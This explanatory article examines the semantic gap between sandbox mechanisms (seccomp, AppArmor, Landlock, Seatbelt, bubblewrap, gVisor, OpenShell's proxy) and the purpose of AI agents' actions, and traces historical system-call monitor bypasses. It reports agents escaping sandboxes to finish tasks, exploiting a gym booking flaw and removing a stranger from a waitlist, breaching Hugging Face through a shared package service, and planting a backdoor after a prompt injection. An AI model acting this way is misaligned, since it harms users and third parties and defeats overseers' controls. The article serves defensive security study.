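# Why sandboxes miss what AI agents do: the gap between low-level controls and the meaning of actions

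## What is the mismatch between a sandbox and an agent's actions?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as running a command or calling a web service, and reading the results. People often run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes, devices and network destinations a program can reach. But the person who set the task thinks in terms of goals, such as fixing a bug, publishing a project or keeping their data private. An action can therefore follow every sandbox rule and still be one that the user or the operator would have forbidden.

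### From a request to a network message

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into three parts: a language model that reasons, a framework that carries out actions on the computer, and a control loop that prompts the model and keeps track of the work. The framework and the loop form the harness, the ordinary software around the model.

The model never runs anything itself, as Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*. It writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments. A regular, deterministic program in the harness reads that text, makes the call, and runs the model again with the result added to its input. This can repeat for many rounds.

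A single action may pass through seven layers on its way to the outside world. It begins as a request in ordinary language. The model turns the request into a plan, which it may or may not write down. The plan leads to a tool call, which contains a command if the tool is a shell (the program that runs typed commands). The command starts one or more processes (running programs). A process can do very little without the operating-system kernel, so it makes system calls, which are requests to the kernel for operations such as opening a file or starting another program. Some system calls send network messages, the only part of the action that reaches other computers. Some actions skip layers, as when a call to a remote service goes from the harness to the network without a shell command.

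Information about an agent's purpose is lost by the time its actions reach the kernel. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the request "find and fix the bug in the authentication module". The kernel receives this as a series of calls that read files, run a compiler and run Python. The calls contain exact file and program names but nothing about a bug, and the same series could serve many other purposes.

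### The principles behind a sandbox

Sandboxes are based on ideas that computer security researchers developed in the 1970s, when the concern was several people sharing one machine. The central idea is the reference monitor, a component that checks requests against a policy and allows or refuses them. It must be tamperproof, check every request, and be small enough to test thoroughly.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which come up often in work on agents. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown. If a program has two ways to send a file and the monitor covers only one, the program can bypass the rule about sending files by using the other. Least privilege gives every program and user only the privileges the job needs, which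 limits the damage from an accident or error.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the security policy to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and elsewhere, includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the reference monitor and the policy itself in this base. It excludes the model and treats it as untrusted, much as a kernel treats any program as possibly hostile.

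The policy's place on that list matters because a monitor can work flawlessly and still enforce a policy that fails to capture what the user wanted. The paper treats verifying that match as an open research problem. Saltzer and Schroeder described a milder form of this problem. In explaining their last principle, psychological acceptability, they warned that a user who must translate his protection needs into a "radically different specification language" will make errors. They were writing about people who set permissions for other people and their programs. With agents, there is a greater difference between the terms in which people mean a policy and the terms in which the enforcing layer represents events. This difference is usually called the semantic gap. Better infrastructure of the existing kind does not close it. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of Kubernetes,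 the widely used software for managing containers, which can run agents well but is limited in what it can reason about and enforce on their behalf.

### An API key goes to GitHub

Adam and colleagues describe how an agent can leak a secret during ordinary work, without an attacker or malicious text. A developer asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from another one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. The file contains an API key, a secret string that gives its holder access to an online service. The agent copies the file, then uploads the project, including the key, using ordinary commands in Git, the program that records versions of code and uploads them. Adam and colleagues report that they saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2025.

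An observer at each layer would see roughly the following.

| Layer | Setting up the project | Publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Copy the configuration file from my other project | Put this project on GitHub |
| Model's plan | Find the file and copy it | Record the project's files and upload them |
| Tool call | A file tool, with two file paths | A shell tool, with Git commands |
| Command | None, if the file tool does the copying | Commands that developers type many times a day |
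| Process | The tool's own process, already running | Git and its helper programs |
| System call | Reads one file and writes another, both in permitted folders | Reads project files, opens a connection, sends data |
| Network message | None | An encrypted upload to GitHub, a permitted destination |

Nothing in either column is objectionable by itself. To see the harm, a reader must combine the two columns and also know that one line of the file is a secret, which neither column shows. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system built around agents, points out that system calls for opening, reading, writing and connecting are neutral in isolation but in combination can express behaviour far beyond the original task. Even a single call can be hard to interpret. Adam and colleagues note that the same write call may change a file, send data over a network connection or pass a message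 to another process on the same machine. Git adds a small complication because it keeps a compressed copy of every file it records. The process that does the upload reads those copies and need not open the configuration file.

The experiment also had a control, a harmless version of the scenario in which the file contains only a debugging setting and the developer makes the same two requests. Below the tool call, the events in the two versions are practically identical. Adam and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of both inside a sandbox that applied one fixed policy to the whole set of tools, and it let both uploads through. Refusing all network access would have stopped the leak, but it would also have kept the harmless project from being published. The test is small and doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. However often they do, a fixed rule about file names and destinations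 cannot distinguish two cases in which both are the same.

Checking the user's request helps less here than one might expect, because the user asked for both steps and, read literally, the request to publish the project covers the configuration file too. The upload is a leak because nearly every developer assumes that keys stay private, though few would bother to say so. Adam and colleagues made the model aware of what was in the file, but the upload still went ahead. The components that could have enforced a rule therefore lacked the relevant fact, which was available only to the model, and nobody can rely on the model to enforce a rule.

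The lower layers have advantages. The *AgentSpy* system (2026) records the system calls and network traffic of an agent and of every program the agent starts. Its evidence is deterministic and does not depend on the agent's account of what it did. Monitors built into the harness are easier to bypass, and Zheng and colleagues observe that a single shell command can move the agent's work outside what these monitors cover.

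Zheng and colleagues also describe a case that both kinds of monitor miss. A coding agent reads a web page containing a prompt injection (text that steers an agent into actions its user did not intend) and inserts a back door into the code it was supposed to tidy up. A monitor in the harness might record that a script ran successfully, while a monitor in the kernel records that a shell wrote to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither reveals the back door. *AgentKernel* (2026), another operating-system design, describes a more general trade-off between sandboxes, which it says programs cannot bypass but which do not detect intent, and guardrails, which check the meaning of an agent's requests but are easier to get around. Agents have broken out of some sandboxes, so "cannot bypass" is too strong, but the contrast seems broadly right.

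### The missing layers

Conventional software also has a semantic gap, but it is mostly manageable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to the several layers between the hardware and the user, each of which can apply rules in its own terms. The kernel can restrict which programs write to which folders, but it can't decide which cookies (the small records that websites leave in a browser) go to which site, because it doesn't distinguish cookies from other data. The browser applies that rule instead. According to the paper, an agent turns a very broad instruction directly into low-level actions, with no layer in between where a rule about the task could apply.

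The paper connects this with how agents get their tasks. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can approve them at installation. An agent has no app developer to do this, and its user makes up the task on the spot, in ordinary language, and may change it halfway through. The possible actions are also open-ended, because an agent can combine tools as it goes and follow links that nobody listed in advance. Provable enforcement normally needs a well-defined set of actions and a policy with an exact meaning. An instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" provides neither, because what counts as sensitive depends on the context.

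The argument is somewhat overstated. Tool calls are themselves a layer, and a call to a narrow tool can carry a good deal of meaning. If a tool only sends messages to a named person, a monitor can check the recipient and the text. Adam and colleagues similarly prefer to write policies about library functions, such as the standard function for writing a file, because these have a clearer meaning than raw system calls. An agent that works through a browser is also still subject to the browser's rules about cookies.

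But those rules keep websites apart and have nothing to do with the user's task. Many agents also have a general shell, because programming work needs one, and a call to the shell can contain almost any command. A more careful claim is that agents lack a layer that describes actions in terms of the user's task, and that this matters most where the tools are most general.

### Broken boundaries and permitted harm

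When people say that an agent "escaped", they may mean either of two failures. In the first, the boundary fails and the agent reaches a file, machine or network that the sandbox was supposed to block. In the second, the boundary holds and the agent does harm with access it already had, as in the GitHub case. Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of "unauthorized" covers both, since it includes any release or change of information that goes against the wishes of the person who controls it, and "possibly even" against the constraints that the system is supposed to enforce.

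Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. In a separate incident, files left through a web domain on the approved list, and Anthropic concluded that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated".

In a more public case, *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) relays a report by the broadcaster ABC about a man who asked an agent running on Claude to book him a class at a gym in Australia. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software that let it book months further ahead than the system was supposed to allow. It also removed another person from a waitlist, which the man had not asked it to do. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes this from failures of containment. The agent never escaped anything, and no isolation boundary would have stopped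 it, because its access limits covered which part of the booking service it could call, not whose booking it could change.

That is right about the sandbox, but it is less clear that the agent's access was, in CoSAI's words, "legitimately granted". The gym presumably never meant to let one customer remove another, so the boundary that failed was the gym's.

Whether an incident counts as a break can also depend on which boundary you look at. In July 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they got around their network restrictions through a shared software package service. Each sandbox was allowed to contact that service, but the isolation of the network as a whole had failed. The paper traces the failure to violations of the principles above. Mediation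 was incomplete because the service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. Privilege was too broad because access intended for fetching packages became general internet access. Information also flowed where it should not have, since agents in separate runs could communicate through the service.

The two kinds of failure need different repairs. When a boundary breaks, engineers have to fix the flaw in the sandbox or the services around it, close the unchecked path, and reduce the amount of code that everything else depends on. Those repairs would not have kept the API key off GitHub. To prevent permitted harm, engineers have to grant less access or write rules based on more than files and destinations. Permitted harm is also harder to find afterwards. Anthropic notes that after a poisoned tool result steers an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised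 call.

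## What can each kind of sandbox see and refuse?

Most sandboxes for agents combine several mechanisms. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. OpenShell is an open-source system for running agents, backed by NVIDIA, Red Hat and other companies. It combines the Linux kernel features seccomp and Landlock with a private network and an egress proxy, which all outgoing network traffic must pass through. Each mechanism acts on a different kind of event and has different information when it does. Its rules can use only that information, and this limits which harmful actions even a well-written policy can refuse.

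### Filtering system calls with seccomp

Seccomp runs a small filter program every time a process makes a system call. The filter receives a number identifying the type of call, a code for the processor architecture, and the call's arguments as they stand in the processor's registers (small slots that hold numbers). It then returns a verdict. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* lists eight verdicts, including running the call, running it and logging it, returning an error, passing the decision to another program, and killing the process. If a process has several filters, the strictest verdict applies, and any program the process starts inherits the filters.

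Numbers are enough for some useful rules. When a program creates a socket (its end of a network connection), it passes the type of network as a number. OpenShell's filter uses that number to allow ordinary internet sockets and refuse Bluetooth ones. It also refuses some calls whatever their arguments, such as those that attach a new file system or read another process's memory. Few agents need these calls, and an attacker could use them to escape the sandbox.

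A file name, however, is text and does not fit in a register. To open a file, a program stores the name in its own memory and passes the kernel a pointer, which is the address where the name begins. A seccomp filter gets this address but cannot read what is stored there, so it cannot tell whether the program is opening a source file or a list of passwords. Likewise, a program that connects to another computer passes a pointer to the destination's details, so the filter can tell that the program is making a connection, but not where to.

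The kernel's developers deliberately prevented seccomp filters from following pointers. A program can change its own memory at any time, so it could show a filter a harmless name and replace it before the kernel read it. Several older system-call sandboxes had this weakness. Seccomp filters avoid it, but they cannot check the name at all.

A developer who needs to check the file name can have the filter pass the call to a supervising program outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the name into its own memory and checks the copy. It can then open the file itself and hand the open file to the sandboxed program, so changing the original name after the check has no effect. This is slower, and the supervisor becomes part of the trusted computing base.

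Even an argument that is a plain number may mean little by itself. MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) give the example of a file descriptor, the small number that stands for a file a program has already opened. Whether descriptor 5 is "good or bad" depends on a table that the kernel keeps for that process. Similarly, the file that a short name such as "x" refers to depends on the program's current folder. Call numbers also differ between processor architectures, so the Linux kernel documentation tells developers always to check the architecture code first.

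The seccomp documentation states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." Seccomp is meant to reduce the amount of kernel code a program can reach, and therefore the number of bugs it could exploit. The documentation refers developers to other mechanisms for rules about a program's behaviour or the flow of information.

Developers write seccomp filters in BPF, a simple language originally designed for filtering network packets. Its successor, eBPF, is far more general. Once the kernel has checked that an eBPF program is safe, an administrator can attach it to system calls, network traffic or the kernel's own security checks. A program attached to a security check can examine the file that the kernel has found, which a seccomp filter cannot. The monitor that Zheng and colleagues built uses eBPF to record what agents do. But an eBPF program in the kernel still works with files, processes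 and connections, and has no information about the user's request unless another component supplies it.

### Rules about files

Linux also has security modules, components that the kernel calls at fixed points in its own code. By then, the kernel has already identified which file a system call refers to. AppArmor and Landlock are both security modules.

*AppArmor Technical Documentation* (Gruenbacher and Arnold, 2007) describes how AppArmor checks file access. When a program opens a file by name, the kernel follows the path from the top of the file tree or the program's current folder, including any links, and gets an internal record of where the file is. AppArmor computes the full path from that record instead of using the text the program supplied. It allows the access only if a rule in the program's profile (its list of permissions) matches the path and permits the access. The check comes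 after the lookup and before the access, so the program gains nothing by changing the text in its memory.

In one example, a process enters a folder named "foo", a second process renames the folder "bar", and the first process then creates a file in it. AppArmor checks the file's path through "bar", though the first process never used that name.

With such rules, an operator can let a program read a project folder, write to one folder inside it and access nothing else, even if the program runs with administrator rights. The AppArmor 5.0 manual shows that the rules now also cover network addresses and ports, signals to other processes and messages between desktop programs.

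AppArmor identifies a file by its name, not its contents. Gruenbacher and Arnold give the example of the Linux password file, /etc/shadow. If an administrator renames it and puts a new file in its place, a program with permission to read /etc/shadow can read the new file but not the old one. AppArmor stops a program from giving an existing file a second name with more generous permissions, but it has no such protection for copies. A program that may read a secret can write it to a new file, and the rules for the new file's name then apply to the copy.

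Landlock does a similar job, but any program can use it without administrator rights to restrict itself and every program it starts afterwards. That suits a harness, which can apply the restrictions just before it runs an agent's command. The command can add restrictions but can't remove any.

According to *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2025), Landlock controls access to kernel objects, such as files, and leaves system-call arguments to seccomp. A rule covers a folder and everything beneath it, and lists the permitted actions, such as reading, writing, running or deleting files. Landlock attaches the rule to the folder itself rather than to its name, so the rule still applies after someone renames the folder. This makes it more reliable than a rule based on names, but neither kind of rule takes account of what the files contain.

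According to the *Landlock* user guide (Salaün, 2026), Landlock cannot yet control some actions on files, such as changing a file's permissions or looking up its size, and its network rules cover port numbers but not addresses. Nearly all websites use port 443, so a rule that opens this port for one site opens it for all of them.

On macOS, Seatbelt can restrict both file access and network connections. Each of its rules has an operation, a filter and a decision (Deaconescu, Deshotels and colleagues, 2016, *SandBlaster*). The operation is a type of action, such as reading a file or making an outgoing connection. The filter limits the rule to, for instance, one path or one remote address and port, and the decision is to allow or deny the action. In one of the paper's examples, a program may read anything in a folder except a file named secret.txt, and may do nothing else.

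Apple has made these rules more fine-grained over time. Deaconescu and colleagues counted 88 operations in iOS 6, the iPhone system that shares Seatbelt with macOS, and 125 in iOS 9.3. The additions let a policy distinguish more kinds of action, but it still can't distinguish why a program takes them. Apple provides no official description of the policy language, so kerrnel and rsesek (2020), two engineers on the Chromium browser, wrote a short one themselves.

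All three mechanisms check a file when a program opens it, but not each time the program then reads or writes it. Gruenbacher and Arnold say that checking every read and write would be far too slow for AppArmor. A program can usually also keep using files it opened before the restrictions began. Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox* describes how the browser can use this, opening the files it needs before it applies the Seatbelt policy to itself. Because open files stay available, a harness has to be careful about which ones it passes to an agent's commands.

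### Namespaces and bubblewrap

A Linux namespace gives a process its own version of something that processes normally share, such as the file tree, the list of running processes or the network. It removes things from view instead of checking requests against rules, so a program that asks for a file outside its namespace gets the same answer as if the file didn't exist.

Bubblewrap builds sandboxes out of namespaces. According to its manual page, Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, a sandbox starts with an empty file tree, and the harness adds the folders a command needs. The harness can make each folder read-only or writable, and it can treat a single file differently from the folder around it, for example by making that file read-only or covering it with an empty one. A command in a new network namespace has no connection to the outside unless the harness sets up a route.

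Bubblewrap's developers describe it as a toolkit and "not a complete, ready-made sandbox with a specific security policy". How much it protects depends entirely on the options a harness passes to it. A reader who knows only that an agent "runs in bubblewrap" therefore knows very little about its protection, because one harness may expose a single project folder and another the user's whole home folder.

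### Stronger boundaries: gVisor and virtual machines

All these Linux mechanisms depend on the kernel that runs the rest of the computer, so a serious bug in that kernel could let a program escape the sandbox regardless of its policy. Google's gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the real one. The Sentry is an ordinary program written in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors. According to gVisor's documentation, it handles system calls, memory and signals itself instead of passing the program's calls through to the host. The Sentry makes only a limited set of its own calls to the host.

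The Sentry has much more information than a seccomp filter because it has to read file names from the program's memory and keep track of open files to do a kernel's work. In principle, engineers could add quite detailed file rules to the Sentry. But gVisor's main purpose is to protect the host, and such rules would still be about files and connections.

A virtual machine gives each sandbox its own full kernel. Edera, which sells this kind of isolation, contrasts it with ordinary containers, whose system calls go straight to a shared kernel. In a virtual machine, system calls stop at the inner kernel. The hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machine) mostly receives requests to imitation hardware, such as to read a disk block or send a network packet. It generally doesn't receive file names or information about which program made a request. Someone who wants rules about files has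 to enforce them inside the virtual machine, or share a folder from the host and enforce them on the host.

A sandbox can have a strong boundary but an imprecise policy. Strength is how hard it is for a program to reach what the policy withholds, and precision is how closely the access the policy grants matches what the task requires. A virtual machine is harder to break out of than a container, but it has no more information about the task, and the hypervisor has less detail about what the agent is doing. If a developer gives a virtual machine a project folder containing an API key, plus access to GitHub, the leak described in the previous section happens just as it would on a laptop. A much weaker sandbox that blocks access to the file containing the key would prevent the agent from reading the key there.

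A precise policy does little good if a program can get around it, but a strong sandbox doesn't make up for an imprecise policy. gVisor's *Security Model* similarly warns that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture," because an attacker doesn't need to break out if the sandbox can reach a vulnerable service over the network.

### Network rules in OpenShell

Network rules can also work at several levels. When a program opens a connection, the kernel has the numeric address and port of the other computer, and AppArmor and Seatbelt can both use these. Users think of a site by name, such as "GitHub", but an address is a poor guide to who is at the other end, since many unrelated websites share addresses and a single site may change its address often.

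The kernel doesn't normally get the domain name. A program first looks up the name to find an address, then connects using only that address. An egress proxy can get the name because the program includes it when requesting a connection through the proxy. If the proxy can also read the traffic, it can apply rules to individual HTTP requests (the messages that browsers and most web services use). Each request has a method, such as GET to fetch an item or DELETE to remove it, and a path that identifies the item.

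OpenShell works at both levels. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the sandbox has its own network namespace, from which only the proxy is reachable, so a program that ignores its proxy settings still can't connect to anything else. When a program tries to connect, the proxy identifies the program from the kernel's records. It computes a fingerprint of the program file and refuses the connection if the file has changed since its first use. It then looks for a policy entry that matches the site, port and program, and refuses the connection if there is none.

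If an entry matches, the proxy looks up the site's address and rejects it if it is an internal address that the policy has not declared. This stops a harmless-looking name from leading to a private database or to the service that hands out a cloud machine's credentials.

If the entry sets a connection-level rule, the proxy passes the data along without reading it. If it sets a request-level rule, the proxy reads each request and compares the method and path with the policy. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it first. OpenShell creates a certificate authority (an issuer of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity) for each sandbox and sets up the programs inside to trust it. Those programs then accept the proxy in place of the real site, and the proxy makes its own connection to that site.

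An example policy in NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* uses both levels. It gives an agent read-only access to GitHub's programming interface, so the proxy allows requests that fetch information and blocks those that create, change or delete anything. The same policy also lets the agent connect to the npm registry, a public library of JavaScript packages. The rule for that connection specifies only the site, the port and two programs, so the proxy cannot distinguish downloading a package from publishing one that contains private code.

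Of the mechanisms covered here, request-level rules come closest to terms that a user would recognise. Red Hat, which includes OpenShell in one of its products, gives the example of allowing GET requests to the public part of a service while blocking DELETE requests to the same site. Rules based only on addresses and ports could not make that distinction.

An HTTP method doesn't reliably show what a request does, because services follow the convention loosely. The Git program sends a POST request, the usual method for submitting data, even when it downloads code, so NVIDIA's reference includes a sample rule that permits POST for one Git path. Some services use a single path for everything and put the operation in the body of the request. OpenShell has special rules for GraphQL, a common format of this type, but each additional format would need its own.

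"Read-only" means that a request doesn't change the server's data, but the request can still send information out, because even fetching a page involves sending text that the program chose. NVIDIA warns that every site on the allowed list is a possible route for leaking data. A request's method and path also don't show whether the user wanted it. If a user asks an agent to delete an old test project and the agent tries to delete the wrong one, a rule that permits deletion will allow it.

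Some of OpenShell's defaults favour convenience. Request-level rules start in an "audit" mode, in which the proxy logs a forbidden request but still forwards it. NVIDIA recommends this mode only as a first stage, until an operator has checked that the rules fit the agent's work. On a kernel without Landlock, the sandbox starts without the file restrictions and logs a serious warning. Operators can choose stricter settings for both if they know to do so.

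OpenShell also blocks any site that is not in the policy and asks a human operator about it. An approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, so an operator who allows a site for one reasonable purpose also allows it for whatever the agent does there later.

### Running tests and copying a secret

Suppose a developer asks an agent to run the tests for an online shop. The test program reads the source code and a configuration file containing an API key for a payment company's test system. It writes a report in the project folder and posts it to a website where the team discusses its work. In another session, the agent reads the same configuration file, writes the key into a report and posts that report to the same website, where many other people can read it.

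In both tasks, the agent reads permitted files, writes a file in a permitted folder and sends data to a permitted site. A seccomp filter receives a series of calls to open, read, write and connect in each case. AppArmor, Landlock and Seatbelt allow both tasks because every path and port is on the list. Bubblewrap has made all the necessary files visible inside the sandbox. gVisor carries out the same operations in both cases, and a hypervisor handles disk blocks and packets. OpenShell's proxy receives two POST requests to the same path. Only the content of the reports differs, and the proxy's rules for ordinary web requests cover the method, path and query, not the meaning of the text.

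The two tasks would look somewhat different in a log, since running tests usually involves more files and processes and takes longer. But these are only differences of degree, and a small test suite may do very little. A rule that refused short sequences of file operations would block a lot of ordinary work.

Sandboxes also make little distinction between programs. In Codex, tools such as Git, package managers and test runners all run inside the same boundary, and OpenAI notes that the boundary also covers every process they start. This helps with complete mediation, since an agent can't get out by starting another program, but it also means that the sandbox treats the test program and a copying command alike.

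Codex also lets users make particular files unreadable, and OpenAI suggests this for local secrets. If the tests don't use the key, such a rule prevents the leak without disrupting them. In the example, the tests do use the key, so the rule would also make them fail.

The other option is to keep the key out of the sandbox. OpenShell does this with the key for the AI model. The agent sends its requests without a key, and a component outside the sandbox adds it. The agent can still use the service but has no key to copy. Red Hat writes that a prompt injection that tells an agent to steal credentials "hits a kernel-level wall". This is true of credentials outside the permitted folders, but the sandbox's rules allow the agent to read a key in the project's own configuration file.

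The table sets out the event that each mechanism acts on and the part of its meaning that the mechanism lacks.

| Mechanism | Visible event | Invisible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | A system call's number and the values in its registers | Which file or destination a pointer refers to |
| eBPF program | Kernel events at the points where an administrator attaches it | What the user asked for, unless another component supplies it |
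| AppArmor | Access to a file by its full path; connections by address and port | Whether a file is a copy of a secret under another name |
| Landlock | Opening or changing files beneath a folder; use of a network port | What the files contain; which site is at the other end |
| Seatbelt | A type of operation, with a path or a remote address | Why the program needs the file or connection |
| Bubblewrap and namespaces | No individual requests; they fix in advance what a program can find | Which of the available files the task really requires |
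| gVisor | System calls and memory faults, which it handles itself | Whether a series of valid calls serves the task |
| Virtual machine | Requests to virtual disks, network cards and other devices | Usually the file and program involved, as well as the purpose |
| Proxy, connection level | Site, port and, in OpenShell, the calling program | Everything the program sends once it has connected |
| Proxy, request level | HTTP method, path and query, or a GraphQL operation | Whether the user wanted this request, and whether its text is private |

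## What do system-call filters and container escapes teach?

Researchers have confined programs at the system-call interface for about thirty years, and others have repeatedly found ways around their monitors. Most of this history concerns broken boundaries rather than harm done through permitted actions. But many of the breaks happened because the monitor and the kernel interpreted the same request differently, which is itself a small semantic gap.

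### Janus and untrusted document viewers

In the mid-1990s, web browsers handed many downloaded files to separate helper programs, such as ghostscript for PostScript documents. Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (1996) that these programs were too large to trust. Ghostscript, for example, had more than 60,000 lines of code. PostScript is also a full programming language, so opening a document meant running a stranger's program. In older versions of ghostscript, a malicious document could read and change the user's files.

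They considered several places to put a defence. Rewriting every helper was too much work. The operating system's existing checks kept users apart but did not protect a user from a program running under the user's own account. A firewall would have needed to understand every file format. An administrator would have had to install any change to the kernel, and a bug in it could have exposed the whole machine.

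That left the system-call interface, where a monitor could ignore what a program did in its own memory. The researchers assumed that a program can do little harm if its access to the operating system is "appropriately restricted".

Their sandbox, Janus, was an ordinary program that used a debugging feature of the Solaris operating system to pause a helper at each sensitive call. Small policy modules examined the call and its arguments, and Janus refused the call unless a module explicitly approved it. Under the sample policy, a viewer had one temporary folder, could read a few shared files such as code libraries, and could connect only to the screen. Janus had only about 2,100 lines of code and did not noticeably slow the two programs the researchers timed.

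Even this simple policy ran into the semantic gap when a program needed to draw on the screen. X11, the system that draws windows on Unix, gave a program either full access to the display or none. A viewer needed a connection to X11 to open a window, but the same connection would have let it interfere with every other program on the display. No rule about system calls could allow the window and block the interference. Goldberg and colleagues instead put a proxy between the viewer and X11, which gave the viewer a complete imitation display inside a single window.

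Janus's designers said it suited only programs that don't legitimately need many privileges. A browser would be harder to confine, mainly because it needs broad network access. A coding agent is harder still, since it needs the network, a shell and write access to the user's project.

### How Janus and the kernel came to disagree

The developers of Janus rewrote it several times, and Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) described the mistakes they made along the way. Many of these mistakes arose because Janus decided whether to allow a system call, but the kernel carried out the call elsewhere, slightly later and with better information.

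One group of mistakes came from duplicating the kernel's records. To apply a rule about network services, Janus had to determine which protocol each socket used. It recorded the protocol when the program created the socket and checked that record later. But Unix has several calls that make an existing descriptor number refer to something else, and Janus did not track all of them. Its records could therefore become outdated, which could lead it to approve an operation that the policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code and other people had reviewed it, yet nobody noticed the problem for several years. The fix was to get the information from the kernel instead of keeping a separate record.

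Janus also duplicated some of the kernel's logic. It determined which file a name referred to, and got some cases wrong because the same name can refer to different files for different processes. The developers eventually had the kernel do this work, which removed several hundred lines of code from the part of Janus that made policy decisions.

Janus can check a system call correctly, but its answer can be out of date by the time the kernel acts on it. If someone changes a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another name) after Janus checks it but before the kernel follows it, the kernel opens a file that Janus never approved. Moving a folder at the wrong moment can have the same effect. So can running several threads (strands of work that run in parallel), because one thread can change memory or a current folder that another is using. Changes to memory matter because Janus, unlike seccomp,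 has to read file names from memory to apply its rules about files.

Garfinkel recounts that the developers considered three rules to make links safe: first banning links to protected files, then banning the creation or renaming of any link, then refusing to open a file through a link. Each rule still left some other way for a link to end up in a path. According to MIT's lecture notes, Linux has since gained a way to open a file while refusing links anywhere in its path, so the kernel checks the path and opens the file in a single operation.

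The remaining mismatch was that Janus guarded the obvious calls for opening files but missed other ways to create files or get information. A program could create a file by crashing, because the kernel may save a copy of its memory. It could also receive an open file from another process, or ask a service outside the sandbox for information that it was not allowed to read directly. Garfinkel calls such services "unhelpful processes", and the package service in the Hugging Face incident was a much larger example. Two sandboxed programs could pool their permissions if one could read secrets and the other could use the network.

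Indirect routes are harder to fix than stale records. A developer can correct a stale record by querying the kernel, but complete mediation requires a full list of the ways a Unix program can affect a file, and nobody had one. Also, when a program acts through an outside service, the service has permission to do what it does. The problem is which program made the request, and the kernel's record of the service's own calls does not normally include that.

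Refusing a system call could also leave a program with administrator rights it had tried to give up. Garfinkel found several common programs that never checked whether giving up their rights had worked, so they carried on with full rights if a sandbox refused the call. For such programs, Goldberg and colleagues had been too optimistic in arguing that with a monitor outside the kernel, "even in the worst case, security cannot decrease". Garfinkel recommended allowing calls that give up rights, or stopping the program if the policy had to forbid one.

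### Two repairs: Ostia and Systrace

*Ostia*, by Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, describes a sandbox in which the kernel refuses every direct request to open a file or create a network connection. A trusted process outside the sandbox handles these requests instead. The paper calls this process an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI. It checks the policy, opens the file itself and passes the open file back to the program, which can then read and write at full speed without further checks.

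Many of the earlier problems disappear because the same trusted process checks and opens the files. The program can still change its own memory or current folder, but the trusted process works from its own copy. The trusted process still has to be careful with links, since any process on the machine may change the file system. But it can use the precautions that well-written Unix programs already use, whereas Janus had no control over how a program opened its files.

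A small library inside the program turns the program's ordinary calls into requests to the trusted process. The library does not need to be trustworthy, because if a hostile program bypasses it and calls the kernel directly, the kernel refuses the call. The kernel part of Ostia therefore needed only about 200 lines of C, compared with 1,400 for the later version of Janus, and took a few days to write instead of many weeks.

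Systrace kept the older design, in which a monitor approves or refuses the program's own calls, but changed what the kernel acts on. In *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, Provos (2003) describes how Systrace first converts a file name into a full path with every link resolved. Systrace then replaces the program's version of the name with this path, in memory that the program cannot change, and the kernel refuses to follow any more links. As a result, the kernel should use the same name that Systrace checked.

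Provos wrote that this prevented the races between check and use. Four years later, Light Blue Touchpaper's *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) reported working attacks on a set of Systrace rules called Sysjail and on a similar monitor. According to the post, the problem was the old assumption that a system call happens all at once, and such wrappers "are a bad idea" on ordinary operating systems. It recommended security checks built into the kernel, such as Linux security modules.

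Provos defined a good Systrace policy as one that allows only what the program's intended function requires. Systrace could draft a policy by recording the system calls a program made during a trial run, and a person could then add to it. The Unix account provider monkey.org used Systrace to confine more than 200 users and had policies for about 250 programs. On average, a policy allowed 71 of the several hundred available system calls.

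Setting a program's permissions from a recording of its behavior works for a mail reader because it does much the same thing every day. An agent's task changes with each request, so permissions based on yesterday's recording may block actions that today's task needs and allow others that it doesn't. The method also assumes that nothing harmful happens during the recording.

Provos acknowledged two limits of Systrace unrelated to race conditions. First, it had no information about services that fetch things on a program's behalf, so the policy's author had to consider them. Second, even under a correct policy, an attacker who took over a program could "abuse an application's innate functionality to cause damage". Provos described this kind of permitted harm two decades before anyone ran a coding agent, and his answer to it was to keep a log.

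### Calls that newer monitors miss

Developers still build monitors outside the kernel, partly because these can examine a program's memory in more detail than a seccomp filter can. Their main drawback is speed. In Provos's tests, a trivial system call took 0.35 microseconds normally, 0.46 when Systrace checked it entirely within the kernel, and about 38 when the check required a separate process.

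Some recent tools avoid this delay by replacing the system-call instructions in a program's machine code with jumps to a monitor inside the same process. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025), a study from TU Delft and Ghent University, found five groups of faults in two of these tools, zpoline and lazypoline, which earlier work had presented as general-purpose.

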